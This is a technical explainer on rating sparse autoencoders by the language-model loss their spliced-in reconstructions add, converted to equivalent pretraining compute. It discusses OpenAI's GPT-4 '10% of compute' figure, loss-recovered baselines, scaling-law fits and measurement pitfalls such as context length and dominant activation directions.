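# Measuring sparse autoencoder reconstruction loss as equivalent pretraining compute

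## Background: autoencoders, spliced loss and scaling laws

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train these networks in the hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise. A direct way to test the approximation is to substitute it for the original state and measure how much worse the language model predicts text.

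Few people can judge a spliced loss by eye. The OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) therefore proposed restating it as pretraining compute. With the paper's largest autoencoder in place, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Calculating such a figure requires the loss measured with the autoencoder in place and a scaling law, which is a fitted relation between compute and loss.

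### Cross-entropy and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its cross-entropy loss is the average, over T positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | tokens before t)

Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports its results in nats, as does most later work on scaling. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens is e^(−2), or 13.5%. At 3 nats it is 5.0%. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a much higher loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats.

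Modern language models are mostly transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the vector that runs through this stack the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers looked up in a table. Each layer takes a linear projection of the vector as input and adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Later layers get all their information about the text from the residual stream, so overwriting it at one depth, for all tokens, determines everything the model computes from there on.

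### The sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in a model's activations are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, which works because only a few concepts are present at any one token. If this is right, an activation vector x should be close to a fixed offset plus a sum of a few directions from a very large set.

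A sparse autoencoder tries to learn that set. It has an encoder, which turns x into a longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of x:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

If x has d entries, z has n, with n usually much larger than d. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Training minimises

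‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes latents towards zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The average number of active latents per token goes by the name L0.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) applied this recipe to the residual streams of two small open models, with vectors of 512 and 1,024 entries. Some of the latents it found were active only on apostrophes, others only on full stops or on the token "the".

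The penalty is meant to determine which latents are active, but it also makes the active ones too small. For example, if a single latent z should equal 1 and λ = 1, the training objective is (1 − z)² + z, which is minimized at z = 1/2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured this shrinkage in trained autoencoders and found that it grew with the penalty.

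The TopK autoencoder avoids the problem by dropping the penalty. Its encoder is

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays the same, and the training objective is the squared error alone. The experimenter now chooses the number of active latents directly, where before it was necessary to tune λ and see what came out. Gao and colleagues used this design for GPT-4, with 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens of training data. On GPT-2 small they found that it reconstructed better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity, by a margin that grew with the size of the autoencoder.

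### Splicing and the loss gap

The autoencoder minimises squared error, but this is a poor guide to how much its reconstructions degrade the language model's performance. Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm, because later layers ignore some directions, and errors in those directions have no effect. A few very large activations can also dominate the total squared error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives an extreme case from the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance in the residual stream. The paper's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

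Splicing tests the reconstruction by its effect on prediction instead. It goes as follows.

1. Run the unmodified language model on text that played no part in training the autoencoder, and average its cross-entropy over the tokens. This is the untouched loss.
2. Run the model on the same text again, as far as the layer whose activations the autoencoder learned to reconstruct. At every token, pass the residual stream vector x through the encoder and decoder to get x̂.
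3. Overwrite x with x̂ and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Average the cross-entropy over the same tokens. This is the spliced loss.

The weights of the model and the autoencoder stay fixed during the procedure. The loss gap is the spliced loss minus the untouched loss, in nats per token. The subtraction is necessary because the model would still have its ordinary loss even with a perfect reconstruction. Gao and colleagues call the gap "delta cross-entropy", while Delisle and Tan prefer "splice cost".

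A gap of 0.1 nats means that the geometric-mean probability on the right token has been multiplied by e^(−0.1), a drop of 9.5%. This measures how much worse the model has become at its task, but not whether the drop is large. To judge that, most researchers have put the gap on a scale from 0 to 100%.

### Loss recovered

The usual scale needs a third run of the model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out a typical version of the protocol, on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens: one clean run, one run with the reconstruction in place, and one in which a vector of zeros replaces the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and most other work then report

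loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − untouched loss)

where the ablated loss comes from the run with zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Suppose the untouched loss is 2 nats, the spliced loss 3 and the ablated loss 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%, even though the model has lost a full nat and its typical probability on the right token has dropped from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high only because the ablated model is so bad. A model that ignored the text and assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a lower loss, 10.8 nats, and would score 20%.

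The numbers in the example are realistic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses of two open models, Pythia-2.8B and Google's Gemma-7B, before and after zero-ablation at several places. The table below gives the losses for five of these places, along with the loss gap an autoencoder would have if it scored 98% there.

| Model and place | Untouched loss | Ablated loss | Loss gap at 98% recovered |
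|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, MLP output | 1.970 | 2.046 | 0.0015 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 4, residual stream | 1.970 | 13.043 | 0.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 28, residual stream | 1.970 | 27.866 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 13, residual stream | 2.543 | 30.359 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-7B, layer 27, residual stream | 2.543 | 12.453 | 0.20 |

The MLP output in the first row is what one feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Removing it barely raises the loss because the rest of the stream remains, so an autoencoder placed there must be almost perfect to score 98%. In the residual stream, the same score can correspond to a loss increase more than a hundred times larger. The increase also depends on depth within the same model. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a score of 98% allows nearly three times the increase it allows at layer 27.

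Rajamanoharan and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to replace the activation with its dataset average instead of zeros. This is a fairer zero point because an autoencoder with no active latents could still output the average. The second is to report the loss gap itself. They note that the choice does not affect their own conclusions, because for one model at one place in the model, the original measure and both alternatives are linear functions of each other and rank autoencoders identically. Loss recovered is therefore adequate for comparing two designs, but misleading as an absolute grade. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses it for such comparisons, but warns that small gains in fidelity at a given sparsity need not make the latents more useful.

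Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in evaluation objectives and experimental settings make it hard to say how well sparse autoencoders work. Converting the loss added by an autoencoder's reconstruction into equivalent pretraining compute is an attempt to measure it on a scale with a more meaningful zero. The conversion requires knowing how loss depends on compute.

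### Training compute and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For each token, a forward pass through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, hence 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. Kaplan and colleagues arrive in this way at 6 operations per parameter per token, or

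C ≈ 6 N D

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.

The same compute can buy a large model trained briefly or a smaller one trained for longer, and the resulting losses differ. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They then built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (about 5.9 × 10^23 operations by the formula), which outperformed the earlier Gopher, a model with four times the parameters, less than a quarter of the data and a similar compute budget. Training is compute-optimal when it uses the mix of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. To describe how loss depends on the mix, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

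L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which the second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. Choosing the best N and D for each level of compute turns this into a relation with compute alone:

L(C) = E + K C^(−g)

This is the general form of a scaling law for compute-optimal training. K and g are fitted constants, with g = αβ/(α + β). E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It exists because even an ideal predictor could not always tell which word a writer will choose next. The rest of a model's loss is its reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower.

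E is estimated from the fit along with the other constants, and its value is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the same training runs from a published graph, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and obtained 1.82. The difference of 0.12 nats matters for large models because their reducible loss is small. Chinchilla's is only about 0.16 nats under the refitted formula.

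Some published scaling laws omit the floor, or irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.050, though they noted that the trend would have to flatten before the loss reached zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that omitting the floor can make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value. With the floor included, its fits to the Chinchilla data give g = 0.16 or 0.178, depending on the fitting method.

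At g = 0.178, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66. For a model like Chinchilla, this lowers the total loss by about 0.05 nats, from 1.97 to 1.92. Because the curve is this flat for large models, a loss gap of a few hundredths of a nat corresponds to a large share of their training compute.

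## The GPT-4 result and the argument for the measure

The 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from a single sentence in Gao and colleagues' June 2024 OpenAI paper. A footnote gives the loss recovered, measured against zero-ablation, as 98.2%. Both numbers describe the same spliced loss, although the autoencoder looks very lossy by the first and nearly perfect by the second.

### The experiment

The autoencoder reconstructed the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end, which should contain many features, but not one so late that its activations specialise in predicting the next token. They ran GPT-4 on contexts of 64 tokens, centred each activation vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, and scaled the result to length 1. After training on 40 billion tokens, 7% of the TopK autoencoder's 16 million latents were dead, meaning they had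 not activated in 10 million tokens. That is a low proportion for an autoencoder of this size. In some of the paper's tests without measures to keep latents active, up to 90% died.

The team did not have enough compute to train this autoencoder to convergence, so its reconstructions were still improving when training stopped. A longer run would probably have raised the figure somewhat above 10%.

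Converting the spliced loss into compute requires a reference curve, such as a scaling law for ordinary language models. The compute-equivalent fraction is the compute at which this curve reaches the spliced loss, divided by the compute at which it reaches the untouched model's loss. For GPT-4 the fraction was 0.1. It does not measure the compute used to train the autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues plot separately on an axis marked from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

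### One loss, two scores

A loss-recovered score of 98.2% leaves 1.8% of the ablation damage:

loss gap = 0.018 × (ablated loss − untouched loss)

Gao and colleagues do not report the difference in brackets. If it were, for illustration, 10 nats, the loss gap would be 0.18 nats, and GPT-4's typical probability on the right token would fall by 16%. Zero-ablation at the four residual-stream places in the table above raised the loss of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B by 9.9 to 27.8 nats. The same range for GPT-4 would give a loss gap of 0.18 to 0.50 nats.

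Cutting a large model's training compute tenfold can produce a gap of this order or smaller. On the refitted Chinchilla curve from the previous section, a model like Chinchilla trained with a tenth of its compute would have a loss only about 0.08 nats higher. Either GPT-4's curve was steeper than that, or zero-ablation hurt GPT-4 less than it hurt the two open models, but we can't tell which from the published numbers.

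Gao and colleagues argue for the compute figure because zero-ablation is such a weak baseline that even a poor reconstruction scores well against it. They call the compute needed to train a model of comparable loss "a more natural metric".

A second argument for measuring loss as equivalent compute is that loss recovered counts every nat equally, even though reducing loss by a tenth of a nat is much harder for a good model than for a bad one. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, with its floor of 1.82 nats and g = 0.178, adding 0.1 nats to a loss of 1.98 gives the loss of a model trained on about 6.5% of the compute. Adding 0.1 nats to a loss of 3.0 gives the loss of a model trained on about 63%. If the ablation gaps were equal, loss recovered would fall by the same amount in both cases.

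Progress also looks different on the two scales. If a better autoencoder halved GPT-4's loss gap, loss recovered would rise from 98.2% to 99.1%, which looks negligible. The compute-equivalent fraction would rise from 10% to nearly 30%, at the same value of g.

### What the paper leaves out

Nobody outside OpenAI can recompute the 10% from the paper, because it doesn't give the untouched loss, the spliced loss, or the ablated loss needed to work back from 98.2%. The closest it comes is a graph of GPT-4 loss gaps for autoencoders trained to compare activation functions, all with about 128 active latents per token. Its axis is marked at 0.4, 0.6 and 1 nat. The graph omits the 16-million-latent autoencoder, which was the largest in the paper and presumably did better than these. Gao and colleagues also say they are less confident about the graphed runs than about the matching ones on GPT-2 small.

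The reference curve is missing too. An obvious candidate is the series of smaller models on which Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders, to show that larger language models need more latents for the same reconstruction error. These models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, with pretraining compute ranging from about a millionth of GPT-4's up to GPT-4 itself. Their losses would make a good reference curve because the data, tokenizer and architecture would all match. But the paper does not say that the 10% figure came from them, and a curve from other models could have produced a different figure. It also does not say whether the losses on the curve came from 64-token contexts. Models predict worse when they have less text to go on, so a curve measured on longer contexts would not be comparable with the spliced loss.

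The figure is a round number from one autoencoder, reported without an error range. It is unknown how much the figure would change with a different fit to the reference curve or a different sample of text.

The sentence with the 10% also omits k, the number of latents active on each token. This matters because a larger k makes reconstruction easier. The paper contains a fitted formula that gives some idea of how much. It predicts the reconstruction error of GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the mean activation:

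error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where n is the number of latents. Extrapolated to 16 million latents, it gives an error of about 0.30 at k = 32 and 0.19 at k = 512. A compute-equivalent fraction of 10% would be a better result at the first setting than at the second, since fewer active latents per token leave less for a person to interpret.

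Gao and colleagues later published the paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. That version has the same sentence and footnote, and adds no losses, curve or error range.

Both versions acknowledge that 64 tokens may be too few to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. They also report that tokens later in a context are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then. The 10% figure may therefore somewhat overstate how well the autoencoder would do on long documents.

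### From the paper to the public figure

OpenAI lists the result among the limitations in its public announcement of the work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). It writes that passing GPT-4's activations through the autoencoder gives performance equivalent to a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". "Performance" is broader than the paper's term, "language modeling loss". The experiment measured how well GPT-4 predicted text with the autoencoder in place, and did not compare the spliced model with a smaller one at answering questions or writing code.

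OpenAI suggests that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. A billion would be about 60 times the size of the GPT-4 autoencoder. The second term of the fitted formula above does not depend on n, so adding latents at a fixed k does not reduce it. At k = 128 and 16 million latents, that term accounts for 0.18 of the total error of 0.23. It cannot be a hard limit because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a large enough autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly. But if the formula holds for a while beyond the sizes they tested, adding latents at a fixed k will close the loss gap slowly.

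The number has since become a standard illustration of how much autoencoders lose. For instance, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) uses it to show that putting reconstructions back into a model raises the loss significantly.

### Earlier comparisons with smaller models

Researchers had been making this kind of comparison informally for some months. On 2 February 2024, Bloom released twelve autoencoders with about 25,000 latents each in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. GPT-2 small's loss was about 3.3 nats on its own. With one autoencoder spliced in, the loss ranged from 3.32 at the first layer to 3.57 at the last. Bloom described these reconstruction scores as pretty good.

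A reader disagreed in the comments, writing that an increase of 0.3 nats was roughly the difference in loss between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B on the Pile, the text dataset they trained on. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, and the larger has almost seven times as many parameters, so by the formula C ≈ 6ND the smaller one used about 15% of the larger one's compute.

One reply agreed that something like this was probably true but raised two problems with the comparison. Bloom had used a different collection of text, OpenWebText, and some texts are easier to predict than others. The models also had different tokenizers. A loss in nats per token depends on how much text a token covers, so 0.3 nats per token may not mean the same thing for both models. Comparing GPT-2 small with a smaller model from the same family would have avoided these problems, but it is the smallest GPT-2.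 The reply proposed attaching autoencoders to the larger GPT-2 models in future and comparing those with the smaller ones. Another reply accepted that the scores were good only by comparison with earlier results.

Extra compute also lowers a high loss faster than a low one, and GPT-2 small's loss of 3.3 nats is well above Pythia-2.8B's loss of about 2. Even with matching text and tokenizers, a gap of 0.3 nats would probably correspond to a smaller reduction in compute for GPT-2 small than the 85% that separates the two Pythia models.

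The same reader asked whether the errors would add up with several autoencoders in place at once. Nobody in the discussion had tried this on these autoencoders. The GPT-4 figure also applies to one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing a computation through many layers using latents alone would require many autoencoders, and the fraction could be much lower.

### The proposal and the objections to it

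At the end of April 2024, about five weeks before OpenAI's paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues announced the first version of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) in a forum post. Their main graph measured fidelity by loss recovered. Leo Gao, later the first author of OpenAI's paper, asked in the comments why zero-ablation should be the baseline, and said that it completely destroyed the loss in his own experiments. By this standard, he wrote, GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss, while obviously explaining only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested "the equivalent compute efficiency hit" as a more natural measure.

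His guess about GPT-2 can be roughly checked using the illustrative losses from the previous section, 2 nats for the untouched model and 13 for the ablated one. On that scale, a model with GPT-2 small's loss of 3.3 nats would score 88%.

Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the gated-autoencoder paper, both replied, and neither strongly defended zero-ablation. Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred replacing activations with their mean, especially in the residual stream. Conmy said the team had used zeros mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. Zeros were also a little easier to explain, because mean-ablation requires specifying which data the mean comes from. Conmy added that a revised version of the paper would list the losses themselves, so that readers could rescale them as they liked.

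Nanda also pointed out that the baseline does not affect rankings, and their paper needed only the rankings. Converting the loss to compute cannot change the rankings either, but it gives a sense of how large the remaining gap is.

Both had reservations about the proposal. Conmy's main concern was that the measure takes more resources to calculate. Anyone with a model and an autoencoder can calculate loss recovered, but a compute figure also requires data on smaller language models. Gao answered that small models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. That is a fair answer for OpenAI, which had a series of smaller models in GPT-4's family. It helps less when a model has no smaller relatives, as the discussion of GPT-2 small had shown. Outsiders studying such a model have to train new ones or borrow a curve from other models.

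Nanda's reservation was that it is "a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough". Gao did not respond to this in the thread, and it seems the most serious objection to the GPT-4 figure. Because the curve is flat for large models, a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute, and a small error in the curve changes the compute estimate just as much. Without the curve or an error range, a reader cannot tell how much of the 10% depends on the fit.

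Conmy's other objection was that the measure would not transfer well between different places in a model. Splicing an autoencoder into an attention layer barely affects the loss, splicing one into an MLP layer affects it more, and splicing one into the residual stream affects it most. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, replacing the MLP output at layer 4 with zeros raises the loss by 0.076 nats. In the GPT-2 discussion, a difference of 0.3 nats among the Pythia models corresponded to almost seven times the compute. As a rough estimate, if loss falls evenly with the logarithm of compute over that range, a useless autoencoder that always outputs zeros would have a compute-equivalent fraction of about 60% at the MLP output. In the residual stream at the same layer, an autoencoder with 98% loss recovered would have a gap of 0.22 nats and a fraction of about 24%.

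Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection, noting that one could rescale the compute number into a "compute efficiency recovered". He did not give a formula, but the natural one would set the ablated model's compute to 0% and the original model's to 100%. At the MLP output in Pythia-2.8B, the useless autoencoder would then score 0% instead of 60%.

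Such a rescaling would change almost nothing in the residual stream. Zero-ablating it raises Pythia-2.8B's loss to 13 nats or more, which is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, so the ablated model's equivalent compute is effectively zero. If zero-ablation damages GPT-4 as badly, its 10% figure would stay at 10%. Rescaling would make MLP and attention figures easier to compare with the GPT-4 figure, but it would also bring back the ablated model as a baseline, which Gao proposed the compute measure to avoid.

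## Measuring the loss with the reconstruction in place

Every compute figure is calculated from a loss gap, and small errors in the gap matter. For a model like Chinchilla, a gap of 0.09 nats instead of 0.08 lowers the compute-equivalent fraction from about 10% to about 8%. Seemingly minor choices, such as the length of the text passages, can change the gap by far more than 0.01 nats.

### Text

A model's loss depends heavily on the text it is tested on. GPT-2 small had a loss of about 3.3 nats when Bloom tested it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 3.96 when Delisle and Tan tested it on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Both tests limited the context to 128 tokens. The difference of 0.66 nats is eight times the loss gap of Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoder. A loss gap is therefore unreliable if the spliced loss is measured on one text and the untouched loss comes from another paper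 that used different text.

The gap also varies with the text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models for *Gemma Scope* and measured the loss gap separately on several parts of the Pile. The gap was smallest on a set of mathematics problems, perhaps because they are formulaic. It was largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text.

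Held-out text from the language model's own pretraining mix is the natural choice for estimating equivalent compute, and the losses on the reference curve should come from the same text. This makes the method hard to apply to chat models. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, and found that autoencoders trained on the base model raised the loss on them almost as little as autoencoders trained on the chat model. This is a useful test of whether an autoencoder transfers, but a scaling law for pretraining does not describe a chat model's loss on its own responses, so there is no obvious way to convert the increase into compute.

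### Context length

Two researchers once got very different losses from the same GPT-2 autoencoders. After Bloom released them, a reader tested two with separate code, also on OpenWebText:

| Autoencoder | Spliced loss, Bloom | Spliced loss, reader |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3.33 | 6.45 |
| Layer 7 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

The unmodified model's loss was 3.3 nats. At layer 1, Bloom measured a gap of 0.03 nats and the reader measured one of more than 3, although their counts of active latents agreed closely. They considered several explanations, including different text, padding tokens in the average, and activations from the wrong place in the model. The cause was context length. Bloom had trained and tested the autoencoders on contexts of 128 tokens, while the reader had used longer ones. When the reader cut the contexts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

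The reader's autoencoders for Pythia-70M were also trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, but they kept working on longer ones. One possible reason is that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so an autoencoder trained on 128 positions receives unfamiliar vectors from position 129 onward. Pythia instead encodes position inside its attention layers. The reader's other guess was that training on sequences of varying length had helped. Neither person tested these ideas in the exchange. The reader suggested reporting the gap both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths, which seems sensible for any autoencoder that others might use on ordinary documents.

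Position also matters within the training length, though less. Like Gao and colleagues, Lieberum and colleagues found that later tokens were generally harder to reconstruct. On sequences of 1,024 tokens in Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error started near zero and rose steeply over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then kept rising but gradually levelled off. The loss gap also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, though their measurements of it by position were noisy.

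Short contexts, such as the 64-token ones used for GPT-4, contain a larger share of these easy early tokens. The first ten tokens make up 16% of a 64-token context but only 1% of a 1,024-token context. How much better this makes the result look probably depends on the autoencoder. *AdaptiveK* (2025), for example, describes autoencoders that adjust the number of active latents to the complexity of the text. It reports that, for autoencoders trained on 1,024-token contexts, measures of reconstruction quality varied by less than 5% with position, but it does not give the loss by position.

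### The first token

Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream vector was more than ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. The autoencoder reconstructed this vector very well by normalised error (squared error divided by a baseline), but splicing in the reconstruction damaged the model's prediction at this position more than at any other.

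Their explanation is that the large component exists mainly because attention layers at later tokens attend to the first token when no other token is useful. It doesn't help the model predict the second token, and the model may subtract it in the final layer. If so, the prediction depends on the much smaller remainder. A vector ten times as long as an ordinary one has a hundred times the squared length, so a 1% squared error at the first token equals the squared length of an ordinary vector. The autoencoder can therefore get the remainder completely wrong and still have a low normalised error.

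This works against the advantage of short contexts. If the average includes the first token, that token accounts for about one in 64 predictions in a 64-token context, but only about one in 1,024 in a 1,024-token context. There is no public information on whether GPT-4 has the same problem with its first token.

Some researchers exclude the first token. Lieberum and colleagues, for instance, excluded the special token that marks the start of a sequence, both when training their autoencoders and when averaging the loss. Researchers can exclude a token from the measurement in two ways, which can give different results. They can drop its loss from the average but still replace its activation, in which case any reconstruction error there can affect later predictions through attention. Or they can also leave its activation unchanged, which prevents that effect. Researchers who publish a gap should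 say which method they used.

### Layer and site

Gao and colleagues also compared the layers of GPT-2 small. Normalised error rose with depth and then fell near the end of the network, but the loss gap kept growing. Bloom's autoencoders for the same model show the same mismatch at the end of the network. From the second-to-last autoencoder to the last, the variance explained improved from 91.1% to 93.3%, while the spliced loss worsened from 3.52 to 3.57 nats. Bloom's losses were nearly flat in the middle of the network, but the number of active latents varied from 12 to 71 across layers, so the losses are not directly comparable.

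If other models behave like GPT-2 small, choosing an earlier layer can by itself improve the compute figure. Bloom's first autoencoder sits before any transformer layer has run, where the residual stream contains only the token and position embeddings. It added only 0.02 nats to the loss with 12 active latents, but there was hardly any computation for it to capture. The GPT-4 autoencoder was placed five sixths of the way through the model, where the activations are harder to reconstruct.

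Layer numbers can be ambiguous. Bloom counts from zero and takes the residual stream as it enters a layer, whereas Delisle and Tan take it as it leaves, so "layer 7" may refer to points one layer apart.

The loss gap also depends on the site within a layer, as Conmy had pointed out. Lieberum and colleagues found that the gap was consistently larger in the residual stream than at attention or MLP outputs, even though the reconstruction error was roughly the same at all three.

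### Averaging the difference

Once these choices are made, the experimenter runs the untouched and the spliced model on the same tokens and averages the difference:

loss gap = (1/T) Σ (spliced loss at token t − untouched loss at token t)

Using the same tokens for both runs makes the estimate of the gap much more precise. Some documents are far harder to predict than others, but they are hard in both runs, so most of this variation cancels. Suppose the average loss of a document has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats in both runs, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.99 across documents. With the same 256 documents for both runs, the gap has a standard error of 0.004 nats. With a different set of 256 documents for each run, the standard error would be 0.044 nats, more than half of a typical gap of 0.08 nats.

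The standard error should come from the variation between documents, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. A simple method is to draw documents at random with replacement, recalculate the gap, repeat this about a thousand times, and take the spread of the results. Converting both ends of the resulting interval into compute gives an error range for the compute figure, though this range doesn't include error in the reference curve.

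Sample sizes in published work vary widely. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens per measurement. Delisle and Tan used 256 sequences, which gave about 18,000 predictions per model.

Training the autoencoder also introduces error, because two autoencoders with identical settings but different random seeds will have slightly different gaps. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four very similar designs three times each. On several common tests of autoencoder quality, the best-scoring design changed with each set of seeds. Reconstruction measures were among the few that distinguished the designs. Chanin also ran each test five times on one fixed autoencoder, and calculated that two single scores must differ by about 3.9 times the standard deviation of these repeats before the difference is reliable at the 95%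 level. The paper did not cover the error in a compute figure, but the same rule could apply to repeated measurements of the loss gap.

Published gaps are not always in nats, so readers should check how a paper defines them. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), for example, divides the increase in loss by the untouched loss and calls the result "added" cross-entropy. Anyone converting this value into compute must first multiply it by the untouched loss, so a value of 0.05 for a model with a loss of 3.3 nats becomes a gap of 0.165 nats.

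### Carrying the dominant direction around the autoencoder

A few very large activations can make a single direction dominate the variance in the residual stream, which distorts reconstruction scores. To find out how much this direction also affects the spliced loss, Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each autoencoder had four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 active per token. They call the loss gap the "splice cost".

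They then trained a second set of autoencoders with the dominant direction removed. If μ is the average activation and v is a vector of length 1 along the dominant direction, the autoencoder receives

x − μ − (v · (x − μ)) v

and learns to reconstruct that. Before the reconstruction goes back into the language model, the average and the exact component along v are added to it. Delisle and Tan call this a bypass. The table gives the results for the nine models whose splice costs they report, in nats per token.

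| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Untouched loss | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
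| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The bypass helps because the standard autoencoder uses many of its latents to represent the dominant direction. In the three models where Delisle and Tan counted these latents, about 63 of the 64 active on tokens with enormous activations pointed partly along that direction. Such tokens make up only 1% to 3% of the total. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, 27 of the 64 latents active on ordinary tokens also did so, compared with about three in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-1.4B. This probably explains why the bypass helps Qwen so much more than the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the problem is mostly confined to the first token. Excluding that token reduces the dominant direction's share of the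 variance from 97% to 3%, so a bypass can improve little on the remaining tokens.

These measurements of added loss come from one training seed per model and have no error ranges. The added loss fell in all nine models, which suggests that the bypass helps in general, but the reductions of 0.002 to 0.004 nats in the Llama and Gemma models could easily be noise. The result for Qwen is much more secure, because its added loss fell by 0.051 nats and the corresponding improvement in reconstruction was more than ten times the spread between seeds.

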